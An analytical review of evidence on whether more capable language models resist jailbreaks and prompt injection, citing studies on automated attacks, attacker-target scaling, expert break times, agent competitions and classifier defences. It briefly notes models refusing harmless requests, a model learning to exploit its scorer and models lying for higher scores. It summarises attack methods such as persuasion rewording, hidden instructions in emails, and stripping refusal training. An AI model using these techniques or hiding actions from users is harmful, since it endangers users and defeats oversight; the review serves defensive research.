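The largest reported benefit comes from a comparison of two Moonshot AI models. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) attacked ten models from eight developers with an automated method that holds several conversations at once and continues the most promising. Each model faced the same 100 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2 but only 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the same architecture and number of parameters. The attacker had to send about 13 messages per success against Kimi K2 and 67 against Kimi K2 Thinking.

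A 55-point difference is too large to be chance, but thinking time may not explain all of it. Young treats the comparison as isolating the effect of thinking, but Moonshot released the two as separate models, so their training may also differ. Attacks succeeded on 96% of requests against Cogito 2.1, which the study also lists as a reasoning model.

DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the results. It agreed with a separate safety classifier on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. DeepSeek rated more of the answers harmful than the classifier did, which probably made all the success rates somewhat too high. Because both models faced the same judge, this bias is unlikely to have created such a large gap between them.

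Other studies that Young reviews have mixed results on whether reasoning improves safety. In one, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 39% against its non-reasoning counterpart, a much smaller benefit than Kimi's. In another, large reasoning models became safer with thinking switched off. An attack that hijacks visible reasoning reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%. Young's explanation is that thinking helps against general attacks but hurts against attacks aimed at the reasoning. That fits Wu and Xiang's results, but it also means a test using only general attacks will overstate how much reasoning protects a model.

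### When the attacker is also a model

Capability may protect a model against a fixed attacker, but attackers can use better models too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would not refuse to attack. Each attacker wrote prompts that imitated human persuasion and usually revised them after seeing the target's replies. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

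The researchers measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Attackers with higher scores broke more requests, and targets with higher scores usually resisted better. Let a be the attacker's score, t the target's score and p the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, using the best of four attack methods. The capability gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

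and the median relation across targets, leaving out a few poor fits, is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is zero and the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed on 31% of requests. The next table applies the formula to other combinations. The last three rows use 89.8%, the score Panfilov and colleagues assumed for a human attacker.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted share of requests broken |
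|---|---|---|
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 9% |
| 89.8% (human) | 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (human) | 95% | 11% |
| 89.8% (human) | 99% | 0.7% |

In the first three rows, a target that scores 80% becomes much easier to break when a better attacker appears. If the developer replaces it with a model that scores 90.7%, the attack success rate returns to its original level. Under this formula, equal progress on both sides leaves the success rate unchanged, but a deployed system that isn't updated becomes easier to break as open models improve.

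The human rows are more encouraging for developers. People don't become more capable with each new generation of models, so the formula predicts that they will eventually fail on most requests. But a person can use a strong model as a helper, and people also apply what they learn from one request to the next, which the four automated methods don't fully imitate.

The prediction of 0.7% deserves little confidence. With 50 requests per pair, the experiment could hardly distinguish a success rate of 0.7% from zero. Small errors in the exam also have a large effect on δ at the top of the scale, where a rise from 95% to 99% changes it almost as much as a rise from 50% to 84%. And a better attack method would raise the whole curve. The relation did hold up reasonably well in one important test, in which a curve fitted to Qwen2.5 models closely matched the success rates against Google and OpenAI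 reasoning models left out of the fit.

Safety training may also explain some of the robustness attributed to capability, since Panfilov and colleagues had no figures for how much compute developers spend on it. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, while later, more capable Llama models returned to the general trend. This suggests that safety training matters, because Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, and one of the four, the smaller Llama 3 model, seems to have had adversarial training.

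One attack succeeded more often on a set of requests chosen to be unmistakably harmful than on the original set, so ambiguous requests don't explain the attackers' success here. An attacker's average success also followed its scores in subjects such as psychology more closely than its scores in science and engineering. This fits the idea that these attacks work partly by persuasion, but it doesn't establish the cause.

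### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak can make a model less competent. If an attacker disguises a question in a complicated code, the model has to decode it before answering, and may do both badly. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". It gives developers some protection even after a safeguard fails, but the protection shrinks as models improve.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability five of Anthropic's Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. They used harmless biology questions from five benchmarks and, for each jailbreak, kept the best result from ten ways of asking. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the benchmarks.

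| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak. About two thirds of its remaining loss came from one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of less than three percentage points.

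Longer thinking is partly responsible. Without maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 averaged 68.8% under the same jailbreaks. So although longer thinking may help a model recognise an attack, it also makes the model more useful to an attacker who succeeds.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average accuracy loss includes many attacks that would fail in practice. But the strongest one, an automated search for text that evades the classifiers, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found no sign that text better at evading a classifier reduced the model's accuracy more.

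Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out biology research using tools and other agents, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to this setting, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance. The main results also come from a single model family, and nobody has shown that losses on harmless questions match losses on dangerous ones.

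### Frequency and severity

Even if attacks succeed less often, each success can do more harm. Suppose attackers make N attempts, each succeeds with probability p, the model keeps a share r of its ability, and a model with its full ability would cause harm s per success. If harm is proportional to the ability that remains, expected harm is

$$H=N\,p\,r\,s$$

The table compares two imaginary models. The shares of ability retained come from the results for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and every other input is invented for illustration.

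| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 1% |
| Share of ability retained | 66.9% | 92.3% |
| Harm per success at full ability | 1 unit | 20 units |
| Expected harm | 669 units | 1,846 units |

Attacks succeed a tenth as often against the stronger model, but expected harm is almost three times as high. Halving the stronger model's success rate, roughly the reduction seen at the highest level of thinking in the human test of o1-preview, would still leave expected harm at 923 units. If jailbreaks reduced the stronger model's ability by 40%, as in the preliminary test with agents, expected harm would be 1,200 units. To match the weaker model's expected harm by lowering the success rate alone, the developer would have to cut it to about 0.36%.

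The conclusion depends heavily on the invented figure for severity. If the stronger model could do only seven times as much harm, expected harm would fall slightly, to 646 units. Harm also may not be proportional to ability. A model that gets most steps of a dangerous project right may be nearly useless to a novice until it gets the last one right too, and then harm could rise sharply.

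## Tests of deployed models since 2025

The time an expert attacker needs to break a commercial language model varies greatly, even among models released within months of each other. The models that take longer to break may be more capable, or their developers may have put more effort into training, filters and testing aimed specifically at attacks. Developers usually improve both capability and defenses in the same release, so the most informative tests hold one of them fixed.

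### Minutes and hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attacks leading models to test their safeguards, often in partnership with the developers. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Experts needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model and over 7 hours to break the later one.

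Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but they needed a new attack for the second model. Some of the difference may be due to whether the developer had blocked the known attacks. Blocking them is progress, since a novice would probably need far longer than an expert to invent a new one. But AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

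Expert time is also a crude measure, because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) of AISI calls it a "pretty rough metric". According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale, which may be a better measure, scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use.

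Davies credits companies' investment in classifiers and extra training for making models harder to jailbreak. He recalls that people used to think slightly smarter models might understand a situation well enough to refuse to give harmful information, but he has not seen evidence that this is the main reason for the improvement. AISI's report reaches the same conclusion, but it isn't independent evidence because Davies wrote it with D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues.

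His best evidence comes from a single model, which took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer's protection against biological misuse can explain this thirtyfold difference, because some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, cover only one category of request. The model's parameters, training data and general ability can't explain it, since they were the same in both cases.

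The main weakness of this comparison is that the requests differed. AISI notes that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since the developer can block more of it without annoying ordinary customers. The same effort could therefore achieve more in biology than in an area such as fraud. Even so, this comparison rules out more rival explanations than any comparison between different models.

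Developers' choices also make some companies' models harder to break than others. Davies says that the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to break. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to protect. An attacker can easily remove their refusal training and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone else is running.

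### Two public competitions

AISI's claim that capability matters little also relies on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation. Attacks hidden in material the model read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

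The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. AISI compared models' resistance to the competition's attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but a linear relation with GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31).

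The relation is weak, but the estimate is imprecise. If AISI's comparison covers all 19 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.17 to +0.67. At +0.67, capability would account for almost half of the variation. Capability is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the variation, but the result doesn't establish that it explains almost none.

Individual comparisons support the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and considerably more capable, but not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, though this comparison isn't quite fair because o4-mini wasn't in the competition and faced only attacks developed against other models. Zou and colleagues also found little benefit from longer reasoning, which helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally and o3-mini hardly at all.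 OpenAI's own experiments on o1 had been much more encouraging.

Gray Swan's next competition dealt only with hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. An attacker could write in one place the model would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, the attack had to make the model take a specific harmful action and usually hide this from the user in its final answer. Attackers saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to cause, so they had more information than most real attackers would.

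Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

Some scenarios were clearly easier to attack than others. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, and 13 scenarios had at least one success. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each with the same 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one, which would be poor protection against repeated attempts.

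Dziemian and colleagues also compared attack success rates with GPQA scores, and found a correlation of −0.31 with a p-value of 0.3. (AISI's figure matches by coincidence, since it comes from a different competition and different models.) With 13 models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29. They conclude that model family and training recipe matter more than raw capability. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which both scored around 85% on GPQA, although attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

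The three Claude models offer some evidence that robustness improves with capability. Their training methods are presumably the most alike, and the more capable model was more robust in each comparison. However, the gap between Haiku and Opus is a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of 17 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus. The competition also didn't measure how the developers trained their models, so "training recipe" is partly a label for whatever capability scores don't explain.

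The most robust models still shared weaknesses with the rest. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, each of the other models was vulnerable to between 44% and 81% of them. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Anthropic seems to have blocked the simpler attacks without fixing a more basic problem with how these models follow instructions.

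Capability predicts reliability poorly even without an attacker. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much performance AI agents lost when their working conditions were disturbed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by one point on a general capability index, but on one benchmark, one lost more than ten times as much performance as the other.

### When a newer model is easier to break

If robustness came with general progress, each new version of a model should be at least as hard to attack as the one before. Franco (2026) tested this on three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The study began in June 2026 with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1.

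Franco tested all three models with 7,826 harmful requests and two automated attacks. In the first, another language model writes several versions of a request, keeps the promising ones and revises them based on the replies. The second rewords the request once, using a human persuasion technique, without feedback. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

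| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Attack success, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attack success, both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

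Attacks succeeded half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any the company has released, so greater capability evidently didn't prevent the decline in robustness.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not replying. When it did reply, the attack worked about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. A developer who later makes the model less evasive will therefore lose this protection. The difference under persuasion is more worrying because it remains when non-replies are excluded.

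The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a serious flaw because Franco used a newer attacking model for it, and a stronger attacker would make any target look weaker. Franco argues that this can't easily explain the whole pattern, since the success rate of attacks involving child safety under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The direction of the change is therefore more credible than its size. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed to count an answer as harmful. Opus 4.8 comes out worse if one or two are enough.

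Differences within each model again seem to result from targeted work. The two attacks together succeeded against Fable 5 on 21.7% of requests for misinformation, but on none of the requests to develop software exploits. They succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 21.9% of the exploit requests. General capability can hardly explain both gaps, although some requests may be easier to recognise as harmful, as with AISI's comparison.

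### What constitutional classifiers bought

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a good example of what targeted effort involves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of rules describing permitted and harmful content.
2. A language model uses the rules to generate large numbers of training examples, which the developer varies and mixes with harmless text.
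3. One classifier learns to block suspicious inputs, and another checks the model's answer as it appears.

The developer can cover a new threat by changing the rules and retraining the classifiers, without retraining the main model. The input classifier also catches attempts to get around the output classifier. But a classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that depends on the rest of the conversation, such as when the user and the model have agreed on code words.

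Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fix this with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. Running it on everything would take a lot of compute, so a small classifier screens all traffic first and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. If the small classifier uses compute $c_1$ per exchange, the large one uses $c_2$, and a share q of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average is

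$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Suppose the small classifier needs 1% as much compute as the large one and passes 1.5% of exchanges on to it. Together they use 2.5% of the compute the large one would use alone, a fortyfold reduction. Perez and Sharma report a reduction of that size, but the percentages in this example are invented. Their system also reduces compute by using linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity.

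The finished system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. This is a strong but narrow result against universal jailbreaks, because an attack that extracted seven full answers would still count as a failed attack. A complete success may still be possible, since the automated search that Zhu and colleagues studied evaded classifiers almost perfectly.

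Besides classifiers, Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards lists monitoring after the fact, access controls, payments to people who report jailbreaks, intelligence on likely attackers, and a process for responding quickly to new attacks. Most of these require staff for as long as the model is in use, which adds to the expense of the classifiers. A developer therefore has good reason to concentrate safeguards on the most dangerous requests, which would produce the unevenness that AISI found.

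### Figures from 2026

Developers' own figures for prompt injection improved during 2025 and 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already noted that attacks were succeeding less often. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the last figure to 57.1%. A single number therefore can't describe a model's robustness, because the setting can matter more than the model.

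Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best evidence that more capable models are more robust. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its system card, single attacks from the 2025 competition's benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against it, compared with about 18% against the much less capable Opus 4.6. But Anthropic may also have changed its safety training, and the attacks were about a year old by then. Developers can also learn from these contests, since the organisers of Gray Swan's later competition gave them the attacks on their own models.

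Old attacks eventually stop distinguishing between models. TechFeed reports that Claude models had nearly saturated the 2025 benchmark, and that a new one with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios replaced it for Claude Opus 5. The table combines results from the new benchmark and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched late in 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describe the tracker. The two tests may not use the same attacks, so small differences between their results mean little.

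| Test | Model | Attacks succeeding within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 system card | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 system card | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 system card | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 system card | Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
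| Gray Swan tracker | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models ranked close behind the two Gemini models in the tracker, which also covers the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Google's models have improved markedly since the earlier competition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack. The confounding problem applies here, because Gemini 4 is more capable than Gemini 2.5 and Google may well have also worked harder on its defences. Either change could explain the improvement.

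The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, a test of this size can't rule out a true attack success rate as high as about 2.3%.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques for robustness. It is in the best position to know, but it chose the tests, and Astra is also more capable than Sol, which may explain some of the improvement.

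Outside testers continue to find vulnerabilities in deployed models and large differences in robustness between companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, so companies with weaker defences could meet it without a more capable model.

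A model with a low attack success rate can still become less useful under attack. *INFUSE* (2026) measured prompt injection across 19 models and found that attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs, compared with an average of 19.6%. But the attacks also reduced Haiku's score on the user's actual task from 75.0% to 52.6%, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an even lower rate, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs hit a spending limit before they finished.

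A model can also score well by refusing too much. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 says that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures both kinds of refusal, but the attacks it uses are common techniques, not adaptive ones.

### Does capability make the safeguards work?

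Someone who expects scale to make AI robust can accept all these results and argue that the safeguards work only because the models behind them are capable. This is more plausible than the claim that robustness arrives by itself. A classifier has to understand what it reads, and teaching a model to think about safety rules before it answers, as OpenAI does, is useless if the model reasons badly. AISI warns, as Wei and colleagues do, that a weak monitoring model can miss encoded messages.

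To see what the evidence can say about it, let T be the time an expert needs to break a model, C its capability and E the targeted effort. A simple way to relate them is

$$\ln T = a + b\,C + e\,E + k\,C E$$

Here b is the benefit of capability alone, e is the benefit of effort alone, and k is how much each strengthens the other. In effect, the reply is that k is large. Davies' comparison within one model keeps capability (C) fixed and changes effort (E), so it measures e + kC. It shows that effort made a large difference to a capable model, but it can't show how much of that difference depended on capability.

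The competitions have the opposite problem. They compare models with different values of C without knowing E. If k is zero, the relation they find between capability and ln T has a slope of

$$b + e\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(C,E)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}$$

The second term is the part of capability's apparent benefit that is due to effort. If companies protect their most capable models best, this term is positive and the competition results overstate the benefit of capability. If some very capable models come from companies that spend little on safeguards, the term could be negative and the results could hide a real benefit. Correcting for this requires figures for effort, which developers don't publish in a comparable form.

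A cleaner experiment would need four versions, made from two models in the same family. AISI's contrast gives rough values for one row.

| | Little targeted protection | Strong targeted protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | Not measured | Not measured |
| More capable model | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The developer would give both models the same safety training and classifiers, then test each with and without them on identical requests. Capability would have added little if the less capable model also lasted about 5 hours with protection, but the reply would be right if it broke in 10 minutes. A result in between seems most likely, because the larger text classifiers in Howe and colleagues' experiments needed fewer attacked examples to become robust.

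The developer should also test the more capable model with weaker classifiers. Otherwise, a good result could come from the capability of the classifiers, of the model they protect, or both. This distinction matters in practice because a company could protect a weak model with a strong classifier without making the model more capable.

Only a developer could run the full experiment, since outsiders can't retrain closed models or remove their safeguards. A weaker model gives worse answers even when it cooperates, so the organisers should compare its answers with those of the same model without safeguards, much as AISI does. Attackers also improve with practice, and Davies says his team has responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. The organisers would therefore have to give each team the four versions in random order, so that the same version doesn't always face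 the most practised attackers.

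## The case for and against funding robustness research

Someone deciding whether to fund robustness research needs to know how much the problem matters, who would work on it anyway, and how much difference extra effort would make. Grant-makers call these importance, neglectedness and tractability, and often multiply them:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}}\times\frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}\times\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

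The three factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A $1 million grant raises spending by 10% in a field that receives $10 million a year, but by only 1% in one that receives $100 million. If scale will make AI robust anyway, the grant achieves little, however important the problem is.

### Why start early

Hendrycks and colleagues made robustness one of four priorities for safety research, alongside monitoring, alignment and the security of the institutions and software around AI. Their main argument for early work is that safety is hard to add later. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet, for example, began as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches haven't fully fixed it.

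They also point out that other people need time to find the flaws in a defence. A published proof of the four colour theorem went unchallenged for years before someone noticed an error. Flaws have also turned up in defences against adversarial examples, though usually sooner.

The 75% figure is weaker support than it seems, because it describes conventional engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that older safety methods may not carry over to machine learning. Language models are also far easier to replace than aircraft or the internet's basic protocols.

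Some people think robustness isn't important even if scale won't provide it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes the argument that advanced AI will kill everyone no matter who builds it, so stopping malicious users is a distraction. The paper lists this among the "dubious" arguments on the subject. The argument also overlooks that robustness is useful even when no one is malicious, because a model in training can learn to exploit errors in the system that scores it.

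### A crowded field with slow progress

In 2023, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rated the neglectedness of adversarial robustness as low and its tractability as low to medium. The researchers were more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when some components are exploitable, an area they considered highly neglected.

Their evidence on tractability came mostly from image classifiers. DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, scored 84% on unaltered ImageNet images, which ordinary models had reached four years earlier. Another defence, DiffPure, scored 74% on unaltered images and only 43% when an attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 4/255. The researchers call the lost accuracy a "robustness tax", which makes a defence harder to sell as well as to build.

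They still considered some areas underexplored, including realistic attacks, language models, superhuman game-playing systems, and training that aims only to prevent catastrophic errors. People worried about existential risk had also given robustness much less attention than other machine-learning researchers had. A funder could therefore agree that the field is crowded and still find neglected projects in it.

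These ratings are more than three years old and include no spending figures, so a funder would need current budgets for each part of the field. Tractability may have changed too. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute have needed hours instead of minutes to break some recent models, which is fast progress if the aim is to make attacks harder. There has been much less progress towards a model nobody can break.

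### Whether the problems are getting harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Position*. They argue that the problems in research on attacks against language models have become harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in the older work on images, where progress was already slow. They warn that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress.

Researchers studying image attacks could limit the attacker to small pixel changes and count wrong labels, but a jailbreak can use any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. To evaluate a defence against retraining, they have to search over changes to the model's parameters, and a model can have a thousand times as many parameters as an input has values.

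Attacks are also harder to find in text than in images. Following the gradient works well on pixels, which vary smoothly, but text consists of separate words. Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as close to random, and report that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. This is a problem for defenders because adversarial training needs many strong attacks. However, automated attacks have since improved, and one has evaded Anthropic's classifiers almost perfectly.

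Robustness is also hard to evaluate. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, it will block the answers that the judge would count as harmful, and can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't always repeat a test.

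One reply that Rando and colleagues consider, among several, is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors, because a classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" without ever giving a cat that label, while a chatbot can simply never explain how to build explosives. They respond that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions and combine the answers, so it is hard to define what a chatbot must never do and to test whether it complies.

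Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but attribute it to better average-case behaviour and say worst-case security has "barely improved". The distinction is useful, but their argument rests on case studies rather than new measurements. It also gives little weight to partial success, such as a defence that stops all but the best attackers.

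Progress is easier to measure on some robustness problems than on others. In prompt injection, the attacker often has a clear goal, such as making a model send an email, and researchers can check whether the email was sent. It is harder to check whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding, and that scientific work stick to narrow, well-defined problems. A funder could ask the same of proposals, since it can't tell whether its money helped if nobody can say what result would count as failure.

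### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues tried to find out which safety problems general progress is already solving. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". For example, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a "safety" benchmark that mostly measures knowledge.

Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
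2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. If B is the table of rescaled scores and v holds the weights, the models' capability scores are

$$c = Bv$$

3. Compute the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer.

They applied this to 26 chat models, and the single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. They could also estimate training compute for 21 of the models. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

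For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. The table shows their results for robustness.

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger attacks | 45.8% | 48.5% |
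| Human jailbreaks | Templates that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks from an attacking language model | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Machine-learned strings | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network got wrong | 97.9% | |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small pixel changes | −41.8% | |

More capable models did better on the older language benchmarks and on ImageNet-A, but not on jailbreaks or gradient attacks. AdvGLUE, for example, is a robustness test that mostly measures ordinary skill. Its correlation with capability is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the same tasks without attacks, so the attacks barely changed what the benchmark measures.

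The benchmarks ANLI and AdvGLUE targeted language models from around 2019, such as BERT. Ren and colleagues suggest that they may once have measured something separate from capability. If so, scale can help models resist a fixed set of old attacks without protecting them from new ones.

Some researchers argue that if a safety property improves with capability, researchers should usually work on something else, because larger models will probably fix the problem. They also argue that researchers should value techniques that make robustness improve with scale. Once developers had widely adopted such a technique, further money could go elsewhere. A high correlation between robustness and capability can therefore be a sign that earlier research succeeded.

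Capability can also make the remaining failures more serious. More capable models tended to have more knowledge relevant to biological weapons. On a test that gave higher safety scores for having less of this knowledge, the correlation between capability and safety score was −87.5%.

### How far the correlations can guide spending

The study supports funding work on jailbreaks over work on tests like AdvGLUE, but its negative correlations are weak evidence that capability makes models less robust. Eight of the 26 models came from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, so the models weren't independent. Even if they had been, a correlation of −28.4% would be compatible with true values from about −60% to +12%. The results still make a strong positive relation between capability and robustness unlikely for these models.

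A more basic problem with the jailbreak tests is that Ren and colleagues used attacks that other researchers had developed against different models. The tests therefore show resistance to those attacks, but not to the worst an attacker could find. The jailbreaks were also fixed sets, so the results can't be explained by the paper's distinction between "static" benchmarks, which track capability, and "dynamic" attacks, which don't.

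A weak model can also look safe because it can't produce a useful harmful answer. This seems to have affected the results for 27 base models, which haven't been through chat training. Their correlation between capability and safety was −79.2% on human jailbreaks and −65.5% when researchers simply asked the harmful question. Base models have little or no training to refuse, so the second figure probably reflects how well they could answer. Among chat models, the correlation for direct questions was only −18.2%.

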